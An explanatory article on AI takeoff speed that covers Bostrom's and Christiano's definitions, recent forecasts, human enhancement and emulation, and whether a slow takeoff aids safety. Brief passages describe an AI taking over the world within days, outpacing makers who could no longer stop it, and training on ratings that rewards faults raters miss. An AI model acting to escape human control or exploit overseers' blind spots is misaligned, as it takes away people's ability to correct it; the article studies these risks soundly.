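# Slow AI takeoff and its possible benefits, including takeoff after human enhancement

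## What a takeoff is and how its speed is defined

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. If this made progress very fast, people might have little time to notice and correct a mistake. Several writers on AI safety have therefore argued that a slower takeoff would be safer. A few have asked whether people should make themselves smarter, or run copies of human brains as software, before letting AI surpass human ability. Writers have used "slow" to mean anything from a few years of extraordinary economic growth to several centuries.

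Takeoff is distinct from *timelines*, which are how long it will be until takeoff begins. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and far superhuman AI in 2032, the timeline as of 2026 is four years and the takeoff lasts two. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers only timelines. It estimates when AI will be able to do nearly all of the research that goes into building better AI. The model leaves out the later period between AI that outdoes human researchers and *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than the best people at practically every cognitive task. Progress in that period could be faster than the model's trend if the AI had superhuman research taste, which is judgement about which experiments are worth running.

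The two lengths may still be correlated. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates both. An early start tends to go with a short takeoff in its simulations, partly because automation that speeds up research before the start also speeds it up afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is not sure this is right, because if human-level AI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and takeoff could be extremely fast. About three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts towards an earlier start. Whether this change in timelines implies a shorter takeoff depends on whether the correlation holds.

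### Bostrom's three classes and his formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how much clock time they take. A slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Clock time differs from subjective time, because a mind running faster than a human brain would get more thinking done in the same interval. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, also deals mainly with the growth of capability over clock time. Language models did the primary drafting and RAND researchers checked and revised the text, so the review is more useful as a guide to who holds which position than as independent evidence for any of them.

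Bostrom also offered a formula for what sets the speed:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each further gain requires.

An example with invented units shows how much depends on the second term. If a system starts at human level, set at 100 points, and researchers supply 10 units of effort a month while each point takes 5 units, the system gains 2 points a month and reaches 200 in 50 months. If the system instead does the research itself, with effort proportional to its level, it supplies 10 units a month at 100 points and 20 at 200. If the effort needed per point stays at 5 units, growth is then exponential and every doubling takes about 35 months. If the effort needed per point rises in proportion to the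 level, the gain stays at 2 points a month, so the first doubling takes 50 months and the second takes 100. If it halves with each doubling of the level, the first doubling takes 25 months, the second takes 12.5, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

So an AI that improves itself does not guarantee a fast takeoff. One reason Bostrom gave for expecting low recalcitrance was that a new human-level system might find an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources such as spare computing power or a library of human writing that it could read in days. The reply is that developers would already have used anything so helpful and easy to use. A system that reads very fast will have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so it will have gained most of the benefit before takeoff begins. Language models support this reply for text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate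 that these models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Computing power is harder to judge, because a more capable system may be able to get much more out of the same chips.

In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI has taken over AI research, the outcome depends largely on whether the AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the forecasters' median settings, taste improves slightly more slowly. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, though, successive doublings get quicker. Growth in computing power adds to progress in either case, so the model can still produce a takeoff of a few years when the feedback loop is weakening.

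### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different measure in his essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. It is slow in the sense that weaker AI transforms the economy before the strongest AI arrives.

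A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's. Suppose that AI systems short of human level spread through offices and factories from the start of 2030, and that world output doubles by the end of 2033. In January 2034 a laboratory trains a system that matches people at every cognitive task. The system improves itself, and three days later it is far beyond them. Output doubles again during 2034. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because the four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling began, and fast by Bostrom's because AI went from human level to far beyond it in three days.

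A takeoff can also be faster by Christiano's definition than by Bostrom's. A laboratory might take five years to get from human-level to superhuman AI and keep the systems in-house until then, while the economy grows at its usual rate. If releasing them then doubles economic output within a year, the takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Sarma and colleagues note that the definitions can diverge in this way when capability grows quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it.

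Some people who expect a fast takeoff think output is the wrong thing to watch. A vaccine that takes a day to design still takes months to approve, so cutting the design time to an hour adds almost nothing to output. If most of the economy is like this, growth could stay near its trend until some system is powerful enough to get around the barriers, and by then there may be only days left. This is a fair objection to using the test as a warning, but the test still works as a definition because it distinguishes worlds in which AI remakes the economy before such a system arrives from worlds in which it does not.

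Tom Davidson used a third measure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as the first. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. His model's median estimate for crossing that gap was three years. Because the measure concerns what AI *could* automate, slow adoption by firms does not in itself lengthen the period. The period starts well before AI reaches human level and ends when a takeoff in Bostrom's sense is only beginning.

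### Speed and continuity

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from whether ability rises in small steps or in leaps. If an AI's ability doubled every week for ten weeks, it would end up about a thousand times more able, and the takeoff would be short but smooth because ability grew at the same rate throughout. A thirty-year takeoff might consist of long plateaus broken by two or three discoveries that each tripled ability overnight. People confuse the two ideas partly because Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, also expects continuous progress, and his word "slow" has come to cover both. Sarma and colleagues point out that even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes human ability within a few years, may be consistent with gradual improvement.

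People disagree about how continuous a takeoff would be, partly because they disagree about which quantity to plot. Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), as summarised by Sarma and colleagues, found that these jumps become smooth improvement when researchers score the probabilities a model assigns to answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong. However, smooth improvement can still have abrupt effects. As engineers start a nuclear reactor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes might rise gradually from 0.99 to 1.01. The reaction dies away while that number is below 1 but grows by itself once it passes 1.

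People who expect leaps in AI capability often point to chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like human brains but who have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Those who expect gradual progress usually answer that evolution was not selecting for technology. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily than it did among the apes. This weakens the analogy considerably. But a modest change to a brain did once produce many new abilities together, and nobody has ruled out a similar change in AI designs.

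### Two kinds of human enhancement

In some proposed scenarios, takeoff begins after *human enhancement*, which covers any technology that makes people think better or faster. One kind, *intelligence amplification*, leaves people biological and includes embryo selection, gene editing and brain implants. An embryo has to grow up before it can do research, so some of these gains would arrive a generation after the technology. The other kind is *brain emulation*, a working software copy of a particular human brain. Given enough hardware, its operators could run an emulation faster than the original brain or make many copies of it. In Bostrom's formula, both kinds add optimization power. Whether that makes takeoff safer depends on how much of the added power goes into making AI controllable and how much into making it stronger.

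### Forecasts of takeoff length in late 2026

The most specific current estimate of takeoff speed comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. It gives 18 months as the time between the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates the coding work of a leading AI company, and an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This assumes that development proceeds at full speed, with no regulation slowing it. The forecasters gave the figure "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

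More recent forecasts from the group's model show wide uncertainty about how long the same stretch will last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from November, reports the model's published forecasts as they stood on 25 October. The shortest median is 9 months and the longest is 18. Every forecast gives at least a one-in-ten chance that the stretch will last more than 3.6 years, and one gives a one-in-ten chance that it will last more than 15.5.

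The 18 months include some of the run-up to takeoff in the strict sense, because an Automated Coder need not match people outside software. They leave out the final part of takeoff, because an AI on a par with or better than top experts is not yet far beyond them. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the model's builders, estimated the chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder at 30 percent, and within three years at 60 percent. He assigned the remaining 40 percent to takeoffs of three years or more. These are his overall judgements. The model with his own settings gave 26 and 43 percent, and he raised both mainly because it omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

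On a slower view, which Sarma and colleagues call the "persistent bottleneck" position, a decade or more could separate AI that can fully automate research and development from superintelligence. Better algorithms may get harder to find, or progress may come to depend on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. Critics reply that the view's proponents underestimate how much AI could accelerate research, and that very capable systems would find ways around the bottlenecks. By Bostrom's classes, an 18-month takeoff is moderate, while the bottleneck view approaches the short end of his slow class. Hardly any current forecasts have several decades as their central case.

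It is hard to say which view the evidence favours. The AI Futures Project's forecasters describe many of their model's settings as intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. Records of how much AI contributes to AI research, and how much it speeds up that research, would be better evidence, but Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative records belong to the companies.

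All these forecasts assume that nobody intervenes. A later date now in circulation, superintelligence around 2040, is instead the goal of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to prohibit rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research. Kokotajlo set out this goal in August 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Without such a deal, he expects superintelligence within a few years.

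## Takeoff speed measured against human thinking

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 18 months, like almost every forecast of takeoff length, is in calendar time. A brain emulation running at ten times human speed would have 15 years of thinking time in those 18 months. So whether 18 months is long enough for people to notice a problem, argue about it and fix it depends partly on how fast they think.

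The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom describes an emulation running ten thousand times as fast as a brain. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watch a dropped teacup fall for what would seem like several hours. (A cup falls from a table in less than half a second, so the fall would seem to last about an hour.) A takeoff of three days, which Bostrom classes as fast, would last about 82 years for this emulation. According to *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

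Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compared how the same speed-up would look from inside and from outside. One of his starting points is an old argument about chip design, in which engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and AIs running on those computers take over the engineering. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next take six months, and the endless series fits into four years. Physics would stop the series somewhere, but if it got through ten doublings, the AIs would experience 20 years of work with a doubling every two years. People outside would see the first five doublings take nearly four years and the next five take about six weeks.

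In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave up this version of the argument, which he had put forward at seventeen, because chip factories are slow to build and he expected an AI to improve its software or spread to existing machines first. But any process, whether or not it involves chips, can look steady to its participants and explosive to everyone else if its pace depends on how fast the participants think.

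Hutter points out that if a virtual world and all its inhabitants sped up together, the inhabitants could tell only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down. Extra subjective time is therefore an advantage only over things that have not sped up as well. Emulations that run ten times faster because of better chips gain time relative to governments and laboratory animals, but not relative to AIs that the same chips made ten times faster.

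### What enhancement could change

Enhancement could make people think faster or better, increase the number of people thinking, or help their institutions act faster, but only faster thinking adds subjective time.

A person made much more intelligent by embryo selection would still experience an 18-month takeoff as 18 months. She might solve in an afternoon a problem that other people would fail to solve for years, and the case for having smarter researchers before advanced AI depends on gains of this kind. These gains are in the quality of thinking, which is different from its speed. As Hutter says, people are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be unable to do algebra.

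Copying an emulation adds thinkers, but if each copy runs at ordinary speed, none of them gets an extra hour before the takeoff ends. Extra thinkers help most when the work splits into parts that people can do side by side, and much of it does not. Yudkowsky treats time as a resource that lets events happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. To show how poorly numbers can substitute for depth of thought, he cites a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team", in which some 5,000 people typically voted on each of the team's moves. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. Emulations might also cooperate better than the chess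 players did, because one copy could pass on a skill by being copied again.

Yudkowsky estimates that individuals react in seconds or minutes and powerful governments in weeks or months. Sandberg (2018) points out that governing bodies are themselves partly human and partly computational, so they have internal speed gaps as well as an external one. For example, an agency might have software that flags a dangerous training run within a second and a committee that meets once a month. Making the committee's members think ten times faster would hardly help if they still met monthly, but a standing rule that let an official stop the run immediately would help a lot.

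### Months of thinking and months of waiting

A small model shows when faster thought gives people more time. Suppose a takeoff requires *A* months of thinking, measured at ordinary human speed, and *B* months of physical experiment, in sequence. If the people driving it think *s* times faster than people do now, then:

*calendar months = A/s + B*

*subjective months = A + sB*

If a takeoff requires 12 months of thinking (*A*) and 6 months of experiments (*B*), it lasts 18 months at ordinary thinking speed, both on the calendar and as its drivers experience it. If the drivers think ten times faster, the thinking takes 1.2 calendar months and the experiments still take 6, so the takeoff lasts 7.2 calendar months. The drivers experience this as 72 months, of which they spend 12 thinking and 60 waiting for experiments.

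All the extra time they experience comes from waiting for experiments. If the takeoff needed no experiments, they would finish in 1.2 calendar months and experience 12 months, the same as at ordinary speed. The takeoff would be ten times shorter for everyone else.

If AIs do the thinking at *a* times human speed, the takeoff lasts *A/a + B* calendar months. To people who think *s* times as fast as ordinary people, it feels like *s(A/a + B)* months. The table shows how long the takeoff lasts with 12 months of thinking (*A* = 12), first with six months of experiments (*B* = 6) and then with none (*B* = 0).

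| Who does the thinking | Calendar months, *B* = 6 | Subjective months for people, *B* = 6 | Calendar months, *B* = 0 | Subjective months for people, *B* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at ordinary speed | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| People at 10 times speed | 7.2 | 72 | 1.2 | 12 |
| AIs at 100 times speed, people at ordinary speed | 6.12 | 6.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| AIs at 100 times speed, people at 10 times speed | 6.12 | 61.2 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

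Whether the fast people or the AIs do the thinking makes little difference to the fast people if there are experiments to wait for, but a huge difference if there are none. If the AIs do the thinking and there are no experiments, the takeoff lasts less than four calendar days, which even people who think ten times faster than anyone alive today experience as about five weeks. They would have to think as fast as the AIs to experience it as 12 months.

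The model assumes that thinking and experiment never overlap, although real laboratories do both at once. It also assumes that the amount of thinking needed and the length of an experiment don't depend on who does the research, and that nobody's speed changes, although AIs would probably get faster during a takeoff. Training runs must count as part of *B* because they don't finish sooner when researchers think faster, though more chips might shorten them. Finally, the model treats every subjective month as equally useful, although sixty months spent waiting for a result are less useful than sixty months spent after it arrives.

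### How much speed alone buys

Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the value of accelerated time using a device from a Japanese cartoon. Two people enter a sealed room, and a year passes inside while a day passes outside. Nothing can go in or out during that time, so a researcher whose hard drive fails may lose the year, and nobody outside can correct a team that has misunderstood its problem. Everyone inside also ages by a year. If Google sent in its programmers, they would come out the next day with a year's worth of new code, but the company would still have to test, review and deliver it to customers at the usual pace. A world with many such rooms would look much like ours, with bursts of progress in the few fields where a head start is worth these drawbacks.

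This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. In the example with 12 months of thinking and six of experiment, faster thinking can't shorten the takeoff to less than six months, a third of the original 18, because the experiments still take that long.

An emulation would avoid many of the room's drawbacks. It would not age, and it could use the internet, although at 365 times human speed a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. It would rely on the world's power stations and chip factories instead of bringing a year's supplies, and its operators could modify it in ways that are impossible with a person. While waiting for one thing, it could work on another or slow itself down. Gwern concludes that emulations could use much of their speed, and suspects that critics who dismiss "brains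 in a box" are picturing something like the sealed room.

The reply holds for an emulation's total output, but not for how long it must wait for any one result. An emulation could do a great deal of mathematics during a six-month animal trial, but the trial would still take six months. Hutter adds that a mind that speeds up relative to its surroundings has longer to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per subjective hour, and there may be a limit to how much it can do with them. Such a mind would be suited to some AI safety work, such as checking a proof or reading code, but it could not find out how a more capable AI behaves until somebody had built one.

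Faster thinking can overcome some limits that adding more thinkers cannot. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that about 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the last. Adding AI workers can shrink the time spent on the routine part almost to nothing, but not the time spent on the chain, so science speeds up by at most about ten times. On this account, this limit explains why Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than months, although doing it in five years would require a twentyfold speed-up. But a mind that thinks ten times faster reaches each insight in a tenth of the time, except where the next insight depends on a measurement that nobody has made yet.

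A simulation by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, deals with the measurements. An agent searches for useful hypotheses by testing one after another, and a more intelligent agent picks better ones. If *β* is the share of picks that the agent makes with perfect foresight and *r* is the share of all candidates that are useful, then its chance of picking a useful one is:

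*β + (1 − β)r*

When one candidate in ten is useful, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds on 91 percent of its picks and an agent with *β* = 0.1 on 19 percent, so the first makes progress nearly five times as fast. As useful candidates get rarer, the ratio rises towards a limit of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). Even an agent with perfect foresight needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 units when each test took one.

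Luuk built in the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so that gap follows from the assumption and is not evidence for it. The assumption is plausible for many experiments. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, notes that toxicity tests take weeks to months and clinical trials take years. The simulation also concerns the quality of thought, not its speed. In the model of *A* and *B*, better choices of experiment reduce *B*. If people who thought ten times faster were also clever enough to need only two months of experiments instead of six, their takeoff would last 3.2 calendar months. They would experience 32 subjective months instead of 72, though they might use the time better.

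Institutions can deliberately add delays. When Luuk made some of the digital tests wait for authorisation, a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A compulsory one-month review would add a month to a takeoff however fast the AIs were, and people thinking at ten times ordinary human speed could do ten months' worth of thinking in that time.

How much of a takeoff would be spent waiting depends on the field. Yudkowsky suggests looking at whether laboratories close at night. Most do, so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that brains limit the work more than instruments do. Telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock, and doubling the speed of astronomers' thought would mostly mean more waiting for telescope time. The test is of little use for predicting the effect of very large speed-ups. A laboratory that uses its instruments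 for eight hours a day could do three times as much with them before they became the bottleneck. A hundredfold increase would need new instruments, which take time to build.

Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that the delay would seem long to humans. He imagines an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its custom-ordered proteins. He also suggested that molecular manufacturing might soon follow if an AI could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on decades of laboratory measurements, can now predict the shapes of most single proteins, but molecular manufacturing has not followed. This is some evidence against his suggestion, although the people using AlphaFold's predictions think at ordinary speed.

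In some subjects, there is almost no waiting for experiments. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, argues that once reasoning is abundant, the pace of most science will depend on access to instruments, on checking results and on institutions with the authority to act. Mathematics and software are exceptions, because a computer can produce a candidate answer and test it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben says independent review and correction are now the slow part, so people can remain a bottleneck even where experiments are not, though they hold back a takeoff only if the AIs have to wait for them.

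AI research is mostly software, so it may be closer to mathematics than to medicine. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, imagines an AI company with 50 times as many staff, all of them world-class and thinking 50 times faster, and guesses that it would make progress around 20 times faster. A year's progress would then take about 18 days. The staff would experience those 18 days as two and a half years, which leaves room for a good deal of waiting.

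### Keeping up with AIs that do research

On one view, a slow takeoff stays slow only while AIs cannot do open-ended research on their own, whether they lack the intelligence or only the ability to pursue a goal without supervision. Once they can, AIs that think 20 to 100 times faster than people could do 20 to 100 years of research in the first year. Better algorithms found in that year might make them a thousand times faster than people, and new hardware could then make them between ten thousand and a million times faster. Even if no AI were cleverer than the cleverest person, an AI civilisation that had done a million years of thinking might exist between one and four years after the first AI capable of open-ended research.

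One objection is that research is the work of a whole society, so the AIs should be compared with all of humanity rather than one scientist. But perhaps only 100,000 to a million people matter to scientific progress, and running that many AIs looks feasible. The step that needs new hardware is much weaker, because the chips have to be manufactured and thinking faster does not speed up a factory. Defenders of the argument suggest growing parts of the factories as engineered organisms that multiply as fast as fruit flies, which nobody has come close to doing. Without the new hardware, the million years shrink to thousands at most. Even so, AIs only 50 times faster than people would do about a year of thinking every week. Hutter expects that people could record what such minds were doing and study it in slow motion for a while, but would keep falling further behind.

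If the AIs' main advantage were speed, the takeoff could become slow again for people who thought about as fast as the AIs. Most kinds of intelligence amplification would not make people that fast. Embryo selection might produce better thinkers, but it would not make them 50 times faster. Hutter thinks a brain implant would not either, because the biological part of an enhanced brain has a limited capacity and the artificial part would end up doing most of the thinking. That leaves brain emulation, which Robin Hanson's emulation economy also assumes. But the first emulations might run slower than a biological brain if researchers built them as soon as computers were barely powerful enough.

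### Superhuman by whose standard

Enhancement also complicates the word "superhuman". Suppose that by 2060 people have made themselves far more able than anyone alive today, and then build an AI as good as the best researchers of 2026. Some people who have debated enhancement say this AI is below human level, because it should be compared with its makers. The makers could build a better AI sooner than this one could improve itself. If they also kept improving themselves faster than AI improved, no AI would ever overtake them. The people living through this process would experience it as the growth they were used to, even though it would look like a takeoff to someone from 2026.

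The reply is that self-improvement requires a fixed level of ability. A chimpanzee cannot redesign an AI, and some present-day researchers presumably can, so the threshold lies between the two. Making people smarter does not change that threshold, so the AI of 2060, which is past it, can start to improve itself however clever its makers are.

These positions are easier to reconcile than the people holding them seem to think. An AI can begin improving itself once it reaches the fixed threshold, but whether its makers can still understand and stop it, and for how long, depends on how its ability compares with theirs. Suppose, in invented units, that the AI starts at 100 and doubles its ability every year, while its makers start at 400 and take ten years to double theirs. The AI overtakes them in a little over two years. If they could also double their ability every year, it would never overtake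 them.

A single round of enhancement would therefore give people a head start, but a short one if AI was improving quickly. To stay ahead, people would have to keep improving at the AI's pace. Defenders of the fixed standard doubt that this is possible, because developers can revise software quickly, while changing a brain that much would require emulating it or a technology for replacing neurons. Their opponents see no reason for a software problem to be easier than a biological one. But even if the two were equally hard, embryo selection could improve people only once a generation.

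## Why more time and earlier warnings could make takeoff safer

The most common argument for a slower takeoff concerns what unenhanced people could do with the extra time. OpenAI made this argument in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The plan said that a gradual transition would let people see what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also said that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right".

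The argument has four premises:

1. Weaker AI systems show the faults that stronger ones will have.
2. People notice these faults and understand what they mean.
3. People have time to act before the stronger systems arrive.
4. They use that time well.

In a three-day takeoff, nobody would have time to act on a warning. All four premises could be true in a takeoff of several years, but its length guarantees only that people have time, and they could still miss the warnings or waste that time.

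### Faults that more time might not reveal

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that weaker systems will reveal the faults that matter most. His post *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (Wentworth, 2022) starts with the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable machine with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which pulls more hot air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Customers feel the cool air in front of the machine and rate it 4.7 out of 5 stars, and waiting a few years would not make them notice the hot air coming in. Wentworth expects the same of *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue what its developers intend. He thinks developers will fix visible faults however fast takeoff is, so the danger comes from faults that nobody sees.

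His example was messier than he thought. Commenters pointed out that American efficiency ratings for portable air conditioners allow for the incoming hot air. The allowance favors manufacturers, because about 80 percent of the weight goes to a test in which the outside air is less than 2°C warmer than the room. After a long argument, the two sides' best theoretical estimate was that a single hose reduces the machine's efficiency by about 40 percent. Experts knew about this fault and the machine still sold well, so the example shows a failure to act on knowledge rather than a fault that nobody can see.

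In the comments, Wentworth put his argument as a toy model. A group of people can find 80 percent of a system's problems, and the other 20 percent would never occur to them. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, an eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. A simple formula fits these numbers. If *t* is the time spent looking and *h* is the time needed to find half of the findable problems, then:

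*share of all problems found = 0.8 × t / (t + h)*

With *h* at one week, doubling the length of the takeoff from 18 to 36 months raises the share of problems the group finds from 79.0 to 79.5 percent.

A critic replied that the case for more time requires only some chance that every *fatal* problem is findable, not that every problem is. Wentworth answered that it would take a miracle for trial and error to be able to find every fatal problem. The formula helps clarify their disagreement. Suppose a system has three fatal problems, and people are as likely to find each of them as any other problem. The table gives the chance of finding all three, first with Wentworth's figure for *h* and then with a much longer one.

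| Length of takeoff | Half of findable problems found in a week | Half of findable problems found in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | less than 0.1% |
| 18 months | 49% | 11% |
| 36 months | 50% | 22% |
| 10 years | 51% | 38% |
| No limit | 51% | 51% |

Because some problems can't be found, the chance of success can't exceed 51 percent however long people look, and with twenty fatal problems the limit would be about 1 percent. These limits support Wentworth, but even with his figure for *h*, a takeoff of 18 months is much safer than one of a month. Doubling the 18 months barely improves the chance of success if people find most problems within weeks, but doubles it if a typical problem takes a year to find.

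Wentworth thinks that people notice most problems within minutes or not at all, because they either know which questions to ask or don't. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if nobody has noticed a fault in six months, that suggests only that it takes a year or more to notice. If the fault left one end of a house hot, some visitor would probably walk in there within 50 years and ask why. An example in Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) supports the commenter. Laboratory tests of leaded petrol did not reveal its harm, which became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. A takeoff lasting decades might likewise expose faults that would go unnoticed in an 18-month takeoff.

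The same essay describes ways trial and error can fail even when there is plenty of time. In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, and they make the program fail silently. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour has the same effect, because it rewards the AI for whatever faults the raters overlook. In another example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage and never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. He also lists fast takeoff as a reason trial and error might fail, so a slow takeoff would remove only one of the reasons on his list.

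Wentworth does value time for another purpose. He hopes that researchers will develop mathematical tools for seeing inside AI systems, which could reveal faults that no amount of testing would. But he thinks they can learn most of what they need for this without experimenting on weak AI, so the time need not come during takeoff. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replies that long chains of reasoning go wrong without experiments to correct them, and that people's choices before AGI affect whether trial and error will work. For example, when a model shows signs of a fault, a developer might look for the cause instead of training the model until the signs disappear. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere,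 but expresses doubt that this would be a sensible way to build superintelligence.

### Noticing a danger and acting on it

Some people who expect a slow takeoff think that everyday use will make the danger obvious. Many AI researchers came to believe that Facebook's news feed was optimizing for clicks because they used it themselves and disliked the results. Small accidents would be even more persuasive. One counterargument is that companies fix what customers complain about, leaving the faults that customers don't mind. A feed that shows people only opinions they share looks fine to each of them. But others may notice a fault that its victims cannot see. People can tell when their neighbours are in an echo chamber, and critics of Facebook did complain about this.

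People need time to decide what to do about a danger, even after they notice it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological and political events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. The Americans already knew about the missiles, but the extra days changed their response. This is a reason to want a slower takeoff even if weaker systems reveal nothing about later dangers.

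In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If governments are that slow, a few extra months would mostly help companies, which can change what they do without passing a law.

A slow takeoff may also make people less careful. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists checked whether the particle collider at CERN could cause a catastrophe before they switched it on. In both cases there was an obvious last moment for a check. If AI improves gradually, there may be no such moment, because each new system is only slightly more capable than one that did no harm. Developers might then take every step without a full assessment. If each of a hundred steps carried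 a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the total chance would be nearly 10 percent.

Success would add to the problem, because the longer AI improved without a catastrophe, the more alarmist the remaining critics would sound and the more the economy would depend on systems they wanted to switch off. People might also stop checking the AI's work, just as most people no longer check a calculator's answers by hand. On the other hand, engineers can reason more easily about a system that closely resembles one they have already studied, and this advantage may well outweigh these problems. Developers could also make up for the lack of obvious stopping points by naming in advance the levels of ability at which they would stop for a full assessment.

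### More people and better tools

A slow takeoff would give people more time to work on safety and would also change who does the work. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, and most of the work falls to people who are already worried. If it is slow, AI systems too weak to threaten humanity will still cheat, mislead customers and cost their owners money. Ordinary engineers at large companies will then work on these faults as part of their jobs. People who are worried now should therefore try to predict which safety problems companies will neglect.

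In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord suggested that safety work done during a slow takeoff, when researchers could see what kind of AI they were dealing with, might be several times as valuable as work done in advance. The total amount of safety work might also grow hundreds of times over if the public came to care about AI as much as it cares about climate change. If those factors were 3 and 200, there would be 600 times as much useful work. Because a fast takeoff would allow little of this work, they advised safety researchers to prepare for a fast takeoff while doing what they could to bring about a slow one.

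Safety researchers had objected to AI modelled on the brain because it would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered whether people should prefer it anyway. They argued that such an AI might find it equally hard to understand and improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

Their estimate measures the amount of extra work, some of which might be of little use. For example, engineers who test a self-driving car in simulation might fix its behaviour with a thousand special rules, none of which would help anyone control a superintelligence. Adding people also does little to speed up research in which each step depends on the last. New ideas can take longer to spread than to develop, as when scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Every developer with a large enough computer would have to understand and apply the solution, not only the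 people who found it.

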